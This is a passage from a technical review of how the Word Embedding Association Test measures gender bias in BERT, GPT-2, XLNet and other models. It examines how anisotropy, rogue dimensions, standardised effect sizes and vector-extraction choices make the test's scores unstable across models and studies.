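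If part of the 5.206 lies in the large coordinate itself, the normalised difference is smaller than 0.029. The vectors point almost entirely along that coordinate, so changing its value changes their length but barely affects their direction.

The calculation depends on the layer, which Schröder and colleagues do not state. It also assumes that the gender words have values near 180 in this coordinate, but not all tokens do. If every token had a value of exactly 180, the final layer's anisotropy would be about 0.986, but Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.884. Values near zero for about 5% of tokens would be enough to explain the gap.

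A few gender words could be among those exceptions, but the published figure of 5.206 limits how many. If one of the 25 female words had a value near zero and the other 49 words were at 180, the unnormalised difference would be at least 7.2. So unless such exceptions cancel between the male and female lists, 0.03 is a reasonable estimate for final-layer vectors.

### Constant and variable rogue dimensions

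The 1 − α formula mainly assumes that the rogue dimension has the same value for every word, but XLNet's large coordinate varies. A constant value adds the same amount to every cosine and compresses the differences equally, so s gets smaller but its sign, the ranking of words and d stay the same. The sign, ranking and d can all change when the value varies from word to word.

In the toy example, if *he* and *nurse* still have a third coordinate of 3 but *she* and *engineer* have a third coordinate of 1, s becomes 0.11 for *nurse* and 0.05 for *engineer*. *Nurse* therefore appears to lean further towards the male side than *engineer* does. With *engineer* as one target set and *nurse* as the other, d changes sign. The first two coordinates of all four words are unchanged, so the reversal comes entirely from a coordinate that has nothing to do with gender.

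Timkey and van Schijndel tested which case applies to real models. They calculated the cosine of each of the 500,000 pairs twice, once with all 768 coordinates and once without the coordinates that contribute most to it, and squared the correlation between the two sets of cosines. The result is the proportion of variance in the full cosine that the remaining coordinates explain. It should be close to 1 if the deleted coordinates are constant, and close to 0 if they determine which tokens count as similar.

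| Model | Layer | Still explained without the top dimension | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 11 | 0.591 | 0.319 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In XLNet's final layer, all but one of the 768 dimensions together explain less than 3% of the variation in cosine similarity. BERT's layer 11 is almost as extreme, even though it is only about half as anisotropic as XLNet's most anisotropic layer. In GPT-2's layer 11, deleting one dimension changes little because two similar ones remain, but after all three are deleted, the rest explain only 35% of the variation. In word2vec and GloVe, the remaining dimensions explain more than 95% even without the top three.

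The paper's appendix repeats the table's RoBERTa and XLNet rows digit for digit in a table about Euclidean distance, so one of the two sets may be a copying error, but the main text gives 0.028 as XLNet's figure for cosine. The rows for BERT and GPT-2 differ between the two tables and support the same conclusion.

The values of these dimensions depend heavily on punctuation and token position. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, in all four models, the dimensions take distinctive values for full stops, the first token of the input, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different inputs have a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. RoBERTa shows the same pattern, with a mean of 0.564 for tokens in other positions.

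This matters for anyone who runs WEAT on GPT-2 with single words outside a sentence. Each word, or its first piece, is then in first position, where 1 − α is below 0.01. In the middle of a sentence, 1 − α is about 0.38, so the same words in the same model could score nearly 40 times higher. If GPT-2 splits a word into several pieces and the vector comes from the last one, that word is represented by a later position, while *he* and *she* are still represented by the first. The rogue coordinates then separate words by how many pieces they have.

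Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector would remove the rogue dimensions if their values were the same for every word. Timkey and van Schijndel tried this and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Agreement improved in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dimensions vary too much. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, improved agreement in nearly all layers of all four models.

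More recent work also points to variation as the main problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 models on sentence similarity and measured how far cosine fell short of the best of several simple alternatives. The shortfall correlated at 0.95 with the share of total variance held by the coordinate that varies most, but at only 0.69 with the mean cosine of random pairs. In GPT-2, that coordinate holds 41% of the variance. In E5-large, a model trained for comparing texts, it holds only 0.2%, although the mean cosine is 0.70, and E5-large is among the models on which no alternative usefully beat cosine.

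In the nine most affected models, Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance. This eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%. The nine include larger models released years after BERT, such as Qwen2.5-7B, in which one coordinate accounts for 15% of the variance.

These experiments concern general similarity, but the same geometry can reverse a WEAT result. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) found that GPT-2's d on the maths/arts test changes sign after a transformation that evens out the variance. This could not happen if anisotropy only rescaled s. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) presents a multilevel version of the association test that can identify cases where cosine is ineffective and the result is unreliable.

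### Whether the models use these dimensions

A score dominated by one coordinate might still be informative if the model relied on that coordinate to the same degree. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed over 10,000 predictions. The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on word predictions, and zeroing them in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

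Other experiments found much larger effects. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled a few outlier dimensions in all layers at once. Disabling two dimensions raised prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet and from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa. Disabling one dimension in a larger version of GPT-2 raised it only from 3.0 to 3.2.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a dimension can matter in a network's middle layers but hardly matter in its final ones. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outlier dimensions in the last layer alone, the model kept working normally. This agrees with the single-layer results for XLNet and GPT-2. WEAT studies often take their vectors from final layers.

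The finding doesn't extend to all newer models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Zeroing 38 of the several thousand dimensions in a Qwen model reduced its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Training for a specific task can also make these dimensions useful. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that a single one can be enough to perform a task almost as well as the full model, including in GPT-2.

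Even where rogue dimensions affect predictions, they are a poor basis for a gender score. Macocco and colleagues found that in most of the models they studied, these dimensions favor very common words, such as *the* and *in*. Such a dimension can help the model's predictions and still distort the comparison between *engineer* and *nurse*.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the structure of syntax may favour anisotropic vectors. Some of the crowding could therefore reflect real properties of language, which makes removing the dominant directions less straightforward. Parupudi found that in the ten models without a dominant coordinate, removing the top ten directions made cosine slightly worse at judging sentence similarity, because those directions carried useful information.

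## Why the standardised effect size does not repair the comparison: DistilBERT and GPT

The effect size d divides by the standard deviation of s, so any factor that multiplies every s in a model cancels out. This removes two influences on raw scores, the length of the normalised attribute difference and the shrinkage from a constant shared component.

Schröder and colleagues (2024) also prove that d always lies between −2 and 2, so it meets their condition of magnitude-comparability, which s fails. But scores with the same range can still mean different things. A model can get a high d because its two groups of words are far apart, or because the words within each group have nearly identical scores.

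### Why d cannot exceed 2

Take two target groups of m words each, so 2m words in all, and call the gap between their mean scores g. The variance of all the scores is the sum of two parts. One is the variance within the groups, w², averaged over the two. The other comes from the distance between the group means. Each mean lies g/2 from the overall mean, so this part is g²/4:

σ² = w² + g²/4

Since w² can't be negative, σ is at least g/2 (taking g as positive), and d = g/σ is at most 2.

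The published proof gets there differently. It rewrites d as twice the average standardised score of the words in X:

d = (2/m) × sum over X of (s(x) − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean of s over all the target words. A lemma shows that any m of the 2m standardised scores add up to at most m. The sum reaches m only if all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another. This is possible in any model whose average male and female vectors differ, for instance if every X word has the same vector and every Y word has the opposite one.

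The paper adds that the two groups' scores must have opposite signs, but its lemma doesn't require this. If every X word scored 0.30 and every Y word scored 0.29, d would still be 2.

The limit of 2 assumes that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n, the total number of target words. Caliskan and colleagues divide by n − 1, which lowers the limit to 2 × √((n − 1)/n), or about 1.94 for 16 words and 1.73 for 4. Unequal groups raise the limit, which is 2.31 for groups of 4 and 12 words when dividing by n. Two studies can therefore have different limits even when they use the same model.

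### How d relates to Cohen's d

The same split of the variance connects WEAT's d to Cohen's d, the effect size that psychologists commonly use. Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation within the groups, while WEAT divides it by the standard deviation of both groups pooled into one, which includes the gap itself. Write δ = g/w for the first quantity. For groups of equal size,

d = δ / √(1 + δ²/4)

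(The usual formula for Cohen's d makes a small-sample adjustment, which lowers δ by about 6% for 16 words.)

| δ (gap ÷ within-group spread) | WEAT d, dividing by n | WEAT d, 16 words, dividing by n − 1 | Chance that a random X word outscores a random Y word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.73 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 1.94 | 1.88 | over 99.999% |

The last column assumes that the scores in each group are normally distributed. Doubling δ from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 to d, so a small difference in d near its maximum can reflect a large difference in δ.

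In published results, GloVe and word2vec score 1.06 and 0.97 on the maths/arts test, which convert to δ values of 1.3 and 1.2. On career/family they score 1.81 and 1.89, which differ by almost the same amount but convert to 5.3 and 9.0. Because 1.89 is rounded to two decimals, its δ could be anywhere between about 8.5 and 9.5.

Averages of d have the same problem. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) runs WEAT on each hidden layer of BERT and reports the mean d. Suppose two models have two layers each. The first has a δ of 2 in both layers, and the second has a δ of 0.8 in one layer and 8 in the other. The first model has the higher mean d (1.41 against 1.34), but the second has the higher mean δ (4.4 against 2). Neither average is the correct one, so the models' ranking depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

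Some papers also borrow the labels for Cohen's d, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) applies the last two to WEAT. The conversion makes little difference at the lower end of the scale, since a δ of 0.5 gives a d of 0.49. But "large" covers every δ from 0.87 upwards, and it doesn't show how big the gap is in cosines.

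The labels also don't depend on the number of target words. Over all possible splits of these words, d has a standard deviation of 2/√n (if the standard deviation in its denominator is calculated with n − 1), which is 0.5 for 16 words. A "medium" effect of 0.5 is then only one standard deviation from zero, and about one random split in six would give a larger one.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes its WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 as "large". They correspond to a δ of roughly 1.2 to 2.1. The study used two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, to run WEAT on 20 job postings with agentic wording (assertive, ambitious) and 20 with communal wording (caring, cooperative). It uses the scores to support its finding that agentic postings put female candidates at a disadvantage. The direction and significance of the scores are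 enough for that purpose, but not for ranking the two models.

### A smaller gap with a higher score

Since d always rises with δ, both give the same ranking of models when the groups are equal in size. Converting d to Cohen's d would stretch the top of the scale without changing any ranking. The more serious problem is that both scores divide by the spread.

Consider two invented models:

| | Gap in mean s | Within-group spread | δ | d |
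|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Model 2 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 | 1.79 |

Model 2 has the higher effect size, although its gap is 25 times smaller.

The ranking by d could still be correct, because raw gaps aren't comparable between models either. If Model 2 were as anisotropic as XLNet's layer 11, anisotropy could have shrunk a gap of about 0.2 to 0.004, and it would be correct to rank Model 2 first. If the two models had the same geometry, however, Model 2's words would be much less associated with either gender. The effect size is the same in both cases, because standardising removes the information that would distinguish them.

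The same problem affects debiasing studies of a single model. Suppose a method reduces every target word's s to a tenth and leaves the gender words unchanged. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the spread within each target set from 0.05 to 0.005, so d stays at 1.41 and the method appears to have achieved nothing. Standardising removes meaningless differences in scale, but it also hides real changes that are uniform across the target words. If another method halves the gap but cuts the spread to a quarter, d rises to 1.79 and the method appears to have made the model worse.

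The spread also depends on how many attribute words the researcher uses. Each s is an average over those words, which smooths out differences between individual cosines. If all the variation within the groups came from independent noise in those cosines, going from 8 attribute words per gender to 32 would halve the spread within the groups and raise d from 1.41 to 1.79, with no change in the gap. Real cosines aren't independent, so the effect would probably be smaller.

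Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, criticise this practice of treating averages as individual data points. They show that such methods can easily give similar results on data from a null model, which lacks the intended bias.

d can reasonably be defended as a measure of how well gender separates the two groups of words, on the grounds that consistency matters more than distance. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* describes it in almost these terms, as "a measure of separation between the association distributions". A classifier trained on a model's vectors can learn to amplify a tiny difference, so a gap of 0.004 may be as useful to it as a gap of 0.10 if the words fall reliably on either side. For a program that ranks documents by cosine, a gap of 0.004 would usually be too small to matter.

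### Job titles in DistilBERT

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the effect size d measures separation. They took job titles that people stereotype as male or female and calculated s for each title in DistilBERT, using 25 attribute words per gender. They then compared two selections of these titles. The male and female titles were clearly separated by s in the smaller selection and almost separable in the larger one, but the smaller selection had the lower effect size.

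This can happen because separation depends on the titles nearest the boundary, while d depends on all of them. Two groups are perfectly separated if the lowest male-stereotyped title scores above the highest female-stereotyped one, however widely the others are scattered. A few titles with extreme scores increase the spread and lower d, even when they are extreme in the stereotyped direction.

The following invented scores show the effect with four titles in each group:

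| | Male-stereotyped titles | Female-stereotyped titles | Gap | d | Splits that beat the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.09, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.060 | 1.31 | 0 of 70 |
| Overlapping | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, −0.01 | −0.04, −0.04, −0.04, 0.01 | 0.055 | 1.57 | 1 of 70 |

The first set separates the two groups perfectly and has a wider gap. The second has a higher d, even though one title from each group is on the wrong side of zero.

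The permutation test in the last column ranks the two sets in the opposite order from d. When the groups are perfectly separated, no other split can produce a larger statistic, so an exact count of the splits always gives the smallest possible p-value. With eight words per group, perfectly separated groups can have a d anywhere from just above 0.5 to 1.94. At the bottom of that range, the normal curve that Caliskan and colleagues fitted would give a p-value of about 0.16, so d and the fitted curve can both hide a separation that the exact count detects.

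The DistilBERT experiment compares word lists within a single model, not different models. Its evidence of separation comes from plots of s, where separation also depends on the number of words. If δ is 4 and the scores are normally distributed, two groups of 8 words usually won't overlap, but two groups of 100 almost always will, because larger groups tend to include more extreme scores. The larger selection of job titles might have overlapped for this reason alone. So the experiment is good evidence that d doesn't track visible separation, but it doesn't establish that the smaller selection was more biased.

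### Zero effect size with biased words

A low d is also hard to interpret. Schröder and colleagues call a score unbiased-trustworthy if it takes its "no bias" value (zero for WEAT) exactly when every target word is equally close to all the groups. The raw score s meets this condition, because s = 0 means precisely that a word is as close to the male words as to the female ones. They prove in Theorem 3 that the effect size does not.

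The proof needs only four target words. Put two words with different scores in X, and two words with the same pair of scores in Y. For example, suppose that X holds office jobs and Y holds manual jobs:

- X: engineer 0.3, secretary −0.3
- Y: plumber 0.3, cleaner −0.3

Each of the four words leans strongly towards one gender or the other, but the stereotype separates words within each group, so their male and female leanings cancel out. Both groups have a mean of 0, which gives d = 0. The effect size is also zero if both groups lean male to the same degree on average.

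WEAT can miss bias even when its score isn't exactly zero. Moving *engineer* from 0.3 to 0.31 would give a d of about 0.02, and a reader who took that as a measure of the model's bias would conclude that it had almost none. Counting the original score of zero against WEAT may seem unfair, because the test measures whether X and Y differ, and in that example they don't, so zero is correct. The requirement is also very strict, because a set of words counts as biased if even one of them leans slightly.

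The opposite error occurs when the words have almost no bias. If all the target words have the same s, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined, even when every s is 0 and the score should be zero. When the s values are almost equal, d can take any value in its range. If every X word scores 0.000001 and every Y word scores −0.000001, d is 2, the highest possible value. A debiasing method that removed nearly all gender information could leave differences this small, perhaps from rounding error, and their small size would not lower d.

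The raw WEAT score s is therefore trustworthy but not magnitude-comparable, and the reverse is true of the effect size d. Direct Bias, the third score that Schröder and colleagues analyse, is magnitude-comparable but not trustworthy, like d.

### DistilBERT against GPT

Schröder and colleagues repeated the job-title measurement in GPT. The male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped titles had similar distributions of s, and d was low, whereas d was high in DistilBERT, where the two groups were separable or almost separable. They conclude that large differences in effect size can still reveal real differences in social bias. They recommend always reporting the p-value with d, and describe WEAT as useful for confirming a bias but not for quantifying it.

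This is a sensible reading of the two models, though it depends on GPT's score being low, not just lower than DistilBERT's. The comparison nearly amounts to a claim that the test found the stereotype in one model but not the other. GPT's low score doesn't show that its job titles are free of gender associations, since individual titles can still be associated with one gender. A rogue dimension could also be spreading out the scores and hiding a difference between the groups.

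The paper doesn't specify how large a difference between scores has to be to be meaningful. The random splits offer a rough guide for tests with 16 target words. If the grouping of the words meant nothing in either model, each d would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. This isn't a formal test, because scores from real models aren't independent when the models learned from similar text, and they vary less near the ceiling. By this standard, though, the difference between scores of 1.2 and 0.6 is well within what chance could produce, even before considering what the two scores mean.

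## Twenty-one models ranked side by side, and one model scored several ways

In *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021) ran the three gender tests on 21 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The models' ranking by effect size changes with the test and with whether a model distinguishes capital letters. Published career/family scores for BERT alone run from 0.21 to 1.47, almost as wide a range as the 0.14 to 1.64 that Silva and colleagues found across all 21 models.

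### Five models, three rankings

These are the effect sizes for five of the smaller models. An uncased model converts all text to lower case, while a cased one keeps the capitals.

| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 1.47 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| BERT-base, cased | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.78 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
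| XLNet-base | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Uncased BERT has the highest score on career/family and the lowest on maths/arts. XLNet is fourth on career/family and first on maths/arts. RoBERTa is first on science/arts, followed by cased BERT, which is last on career/family.

The most stable result is that RoBERTa scores above both GPT-2 and cased BERT on all three tests. But the maths and science tests share some of their words, so they aren't two independent confirmations. The scores are also noisy. Random splits produce a standard deviation of 0.5, and all but one of the 15 scores in the table lie within two standard deviations of zero, the exception being uncased BERT's 1.47.

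Silva and colleagues mark no gender WEAT score as statistically significant for any of the 21 models. They used a very strict threshold of about 0.00015, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 336 to allow for the number of tests. With eight words in each target set, a score would pass a permutation test at that threshold only if at most one of the 12,870 possible splits of the words scored higher than the real one.

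A simpler explanation for the missing asterisks may be that the team never tested the WEAT scores for significance. The team also ran 16 tests of another kind on each of the 21 models, which makes 336 tests. If the figure of 336 comes from those tests, it doesn't include WEAT.

Silva and colleagues also call WEAT internally inconsistent. Because the maths and science tests use similar words, they expected the two scores to have the same sign for every model, but the signs differ in 6 of the 21 models. None of the 12 scores involved is larger than 0.57, so noise could explain all six cases. Noise is a milder criticism than inconsistency, but noise of this size is still enough to reorder a ranking.

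### Capital letters

On career/family, all eight uncased models score 1.10 or higher, and all 13 cased models score 1.00 or lower. The ranking of 21 models therefore sorts them by letter case before anything else. Four of the models come in both versions, which allows a closer comparison (the first number in each cell is for the uncased version):

| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
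|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.47, 0.30 | −0.33, −0.04 | −0.30, 0.57 |
| BERT-large | 1.10, 0.53 | −0.55, −0.44 | −0.16, −0.05 |
| BERT-LargeM, a variant of BERT-large | 1.60, 0.18 | −0.24, 0.23 | −0.33, −0.15 |
| DistilBERT | 1.64, 0.14 | −0.37, −0.27 | −0.34, 0.57 |
| Average gap | 1.17 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The gap is widest on career/family, where all the target words are first names. It is smaller on science/arts, which has a few proper names such as *Einstein*, and smallest on maths/arts, which has none. This pattern suggests that the gap comes from how the models handle names.

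A model's tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A cased vocabulary may contain *Lisa* as a single piece but not *lisa*, so if the test script supplied the names in lower case, the cased models would have received fragments instead of names. This is a guess, because Silva and colleagues don't say whether they capitalised the names. They do describe a similar problem in ALBERT, whose tokeniser splits *Nichelle*, a name from the race test, into *niche* and *lle*. The average of the two pieces' vectors may not represent a name.

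The paper concludes from its other tests that uncased models show less bias than cased ones, but the career/family scores suggest the opposite.

### Training RoBERTa to a WEAT score of zero

Those other tests use sentences about anger, fear, sadness and joy. The sentence-likelihood test compares the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences with male and with female subjects. The pronoun test compares the probabilities of male and female words in the subject position, given the rest of the sentence, which helps control for a model's general preference for one gender. According to the paper's captions, a positive score in either test means a preference for male words.

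Silva and colleagues used these tests to check whether lowering WEAT also lowers other kinds of bias. They trained RoBERTa-base on SWAG, a task in which the model picks the right ending to an everyday situation from four options. In a second version, they added the WEAT scores to the training loss, so that training would reduce them while the model learned the task. This version chose the right ending 82.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the best ordinary RoBERTa-base.

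| Test | Before any extra training | Trained on SWAG | Trained on SWAG with the WEAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career/family | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.006 |
| WEAT, maths/arts | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| WEAT, science/arts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.0002 |
| Sentence likelihood, anger | 4.19 | 14.4 | −7.74 |
| Pronouns, anger | −0.99 | 10.6 | 37.3 |

The penalty worked as intended on WEAT, but the sentence-likelihood score changed direction and the pronoun score more than tripled. The other three emotions followed the same pattern. For joy, the pronoun score rose from 0.13 to 37.8. (These two tests are on a different scale from WEAT, whose d cannot exceed 2, so only changes within a row are meaningful. The paper's text also describes the pronoun bias after plain SWAG training as female, which contradicts the caption, but the increase in size is clear either way.)

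The first two columns are equally strong evidence against WEAT. Training on SWAG alone more than tripled the sentence-likelihood score and moved the pronoun score by more than 11 points, while the three WEAT scores changed by at most 0.04. This may be because the WEAT vectors came from the model's input layer, which a short round of training barely alters. Silva and colleagues refer to "word-piece embeddings", which fits this explanation, but they don't name a layer.

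The experiment has two weaknesses. WEAT measured stereotypes about careers, maths and science, while the other tests measured stereotypes about emotions, and a model could lose the first kind and keep the second. The results also come from one model and one training task, with no measure of how much they vary between runs. The experiment is still strong evidence that training against WEAT can have large side effects that WEAT doesn't detect.

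### Five scores for BERT on the same test

If effect sizes measured a property of the model, different teams should get similar values for the same model. The career/family results for BERT don't bear this out:

| Study | Version | How the team obtained each vector | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | BERT | Single words; top layer; opening marker | 0.21 |
| Silva and colleagues | BERT-base, cased | Average over word pieces | 0.30 |
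| Kurita and colleagues | BERT | Short sentences; final layer; the word itself | 0.50 |
| Azarpanah and Farhadloo | BERT-base, cased | Single words; sum of last four layers; opening marker | 1.36 |
| Silva and colleagues | BERT-base, uncased | Average over word pieces | 1.47 |

The 0.50 comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They placed the words in templates such as "T likes A", where T is a target word and A an attribute word. To get the vector for either word, they blanked out the other. They also dropped every word missing from BERT's vocabulary, then removed words at random from the larger target set until the two sets were the same size.

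Dropping words could have lowered BERT's score, so Kurita and colleagues repeated the test on GloVe with the reduced lists. GloVe still scored 1.81 on career/family, the same as with the full lists. BERT's low score must therefore come from its vectors.

Kurita and colleagues found no significant bias in BERT with WEAT at the 0.01 level, although the effect sizes were 0.68 for maths/arts and 0.88 for science/arts. They then measured BERT's predictions directly. For *programmer*, they took the probability of *he* in "___ is a programmer" and divided it by the probability of *he* when *programmer* was blanked out too. They did the same for *she* and compared the logarithms of the two results. This score was significant on all three gender tests, with effect sizes of 1.13, 0.85 and 0.96. They conclude that either WEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT or the ways of constructing the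 vectors need more work.

The score of 1.36 comes from Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*. Like May and colleagues, they fed BERT single words and used the vector of its opening [CLS] token, yet their score is more than six times as high. They summed the last four layers, while May and colleagues used only the top one, and the two teams may also have used different sizes of BERT.

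Silva and colleagues report a score of 0.30 for cased BERT-base, while Azarpanah and Farhadloo report 1.36, a difference of 1.06. The four cased models in Silva and colleagues' table (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) differ by at most 0.61. So on this test, changing the procedure affected BERT's score more than switching between these models did under a single procedure. Changing the procedure also reversed the order of GPT-2 and cased BERT. GPT-2 scores well above BERT in Silva and colleagues' results (0.78 against 0.30) but well below it in Azarpanah and Farhadloo's (0.79 against 1.36).

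GPT-2's two career/family scores are nearly identical, which shows that teams can agree. But nobody could have predicted from the scores alone that teams would agree on GPT-2's score but not on BERT's.

### Changing the measure of distance

Azarpanah and Farhadloo also changed the formula, keeping the vectors fixed but replacing cosine similarity with three other measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and Manhattan distance adds up the differences along each coordinate. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the attribute words vary widely.

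| Model | Cosine | Euclidean | Manhattan | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| ELMo | 1.24 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| GPT | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

These career/family scores are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the bias. BERT has the highest score of the four with cosine and by far the lowest with Mahalanobis distance. ELMo has the lowest score with Manhattan distance and the highest with Mahalanobis.

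The Mahalanobis scores depend on an estimate of how the attribute words vary across hundreds of coordinates, and each attribute set has only eight words. Azarpanah and Farhadloo added synonyms and used a method designed for sparse data, but an estimate from so few words is bound to be rough. The score also depends on how the similarities are combined, which requires no such estimate. When they kept cosine similarity but used each word's maximum similarity to an attribute set instead of the mean, BERT's score fell from 1.36 to 0.13.

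### Layers and word pieces

In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) studied the extraction procedure itself. They collected sentences containing each word, averaged the vectors for the word's pieces in each sentence, and then averaged over the sentences to get one static vector per word. They did this for every layer and applied several bias measures to the results. One of these measures is closely related to the raw association score, though none is WEAT itself.

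The table shows three of these measures for gender and professions in the 12-layer models. The first is the average absolute difference between a profession's cosine with the mean male vector and its cosine with the mean female vector, much like the absolute value of s. The second is the average cosine between professions and gender words, both male and female. The third is the absolute value of a profession's cosine with a gender direction found by principal component analysis.

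| Model | Difference of cosines | Average cosine | Cosine with gender direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.031 | 0.319 | 0.074 |
| RoBERTa | 0.008 | 0.855 | 0.041 |
| GPT-2 | 0.018 | 0.646 | 0.493 |
| XLNet | 0.061 | 0.337 | 0.084 |

RoBERTa is the least biased of the four by the first and third measures and the most biased by the second. Bommasani and colleagues cite such reversals as evidence that existing measures are "markedly inconsistent with each other".

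Much of the disagreement between the first two columns comes from anisotropy, which raises all cosines and shrinks the differences between them. A highly anisotropic model will therefore look very biased by the second measure and hardly biased by the first.

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by treating each model's average cosine as its anisotropy and dividing its difference by one minus that figure. This gives 0.045 for BERT, 0.051 for GPT-2, 0.056 for RoBERTa and 0.092 for XLNet. The first three are almost level, although BERT's original value was nearly four times RoBERTa's. The calculation isn't a valid correction for real vectors, but it suggests that most of the gap between BERT and RoBERTa could be geometric.

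Which of BERT's layers appears most biased also depends on the measure. The average cosine rises steadily to a peak in the second-to-last layer, where BERT's anisotropy also peaks. The difference of cosines is roughly the same in every layer. A version based on Euclidean distance is highest at the two ends of the network and lower in the middle.

Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, tested the choice of layer with WEAT itself. They translated its word lists into 24 languages and compared ten ways of obtaining vectors, nine from BERT-type models and one from FastText, a set of static vectors. For the maths/arts test in Tagalog, they report the following scores, among others:

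| Layer | How they combined word pieces | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer (before any context) | Average | 0.262 | 0.299 |
| Embedding layer | First piece only | −0.293 | 0.721 |
| Mean of all layers | Average | 0.155 | 0.378 |
| Last layer | Average | −0.645 | 0.904 |
| Last layer | Opening marker | 0.838 | 0.030 |

The first three methods that average word pieces differ only in the layer they use, but they give scores of 0.262, 0.155 and −0.645. Within the embedding layer, using each word's first piece instead of the average changes the sign. Most of these scores have p-values consistent with noise, and only a researcher who happened to choose the opening marker would report a significant stereotype.

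Mukherjee and colleagues chose between the methods by their "sensitivity", the average variance of the cosine distances between words in the same set. The embedding layer scored highest, but they wanted contextual vectors, so they used the mean of all layers, which came next among the methods they considered. A high variance shows that the method separates words, but the differences may not be related to gender. Vectors from the opening marker usually had very low sensitivity, yet they produced the only p-value below 0.05 in the table.

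### Sentences sampled from Reddit

All these methods give each model a single score. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) calls this a "type error" because the bias in contextual vectors depends on the context in which they are used.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, had already proposed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which takes context into account. It draws sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments, computes an effect size, and repeats this with other sentences. This produces a distribution of effect sizes, which CEAT combines into a weighted average. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2, each word's vector was the top-layer vector of its last piece, and for ELMo it was the sum of all layers.

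Guo and Caliskan found that the size of a bias varied greatly with the sentences used to measure it. They ranked ELMo as the most biased model overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They noticed that the more contextual models, whose word vectors change more with the sentence, had lower scores.

That correlation could be an artefact of standardising. When each target word's vector comes from one random sentence, the sentence adds its own variation to s, increasing the spread in the denominator of d. Suppose two models both have a gap of 0.10 between the groups and a within-group spread of 0.05, which gives a d of 1.41. If random sentences add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in one of the models, its within-group spread rises to 0.11 and its d falls to 0.82, even though the gap is unchanged. GPT-2's low score may therefore reflect vectors that depend heavily on context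 rather than weaker stereotypes.

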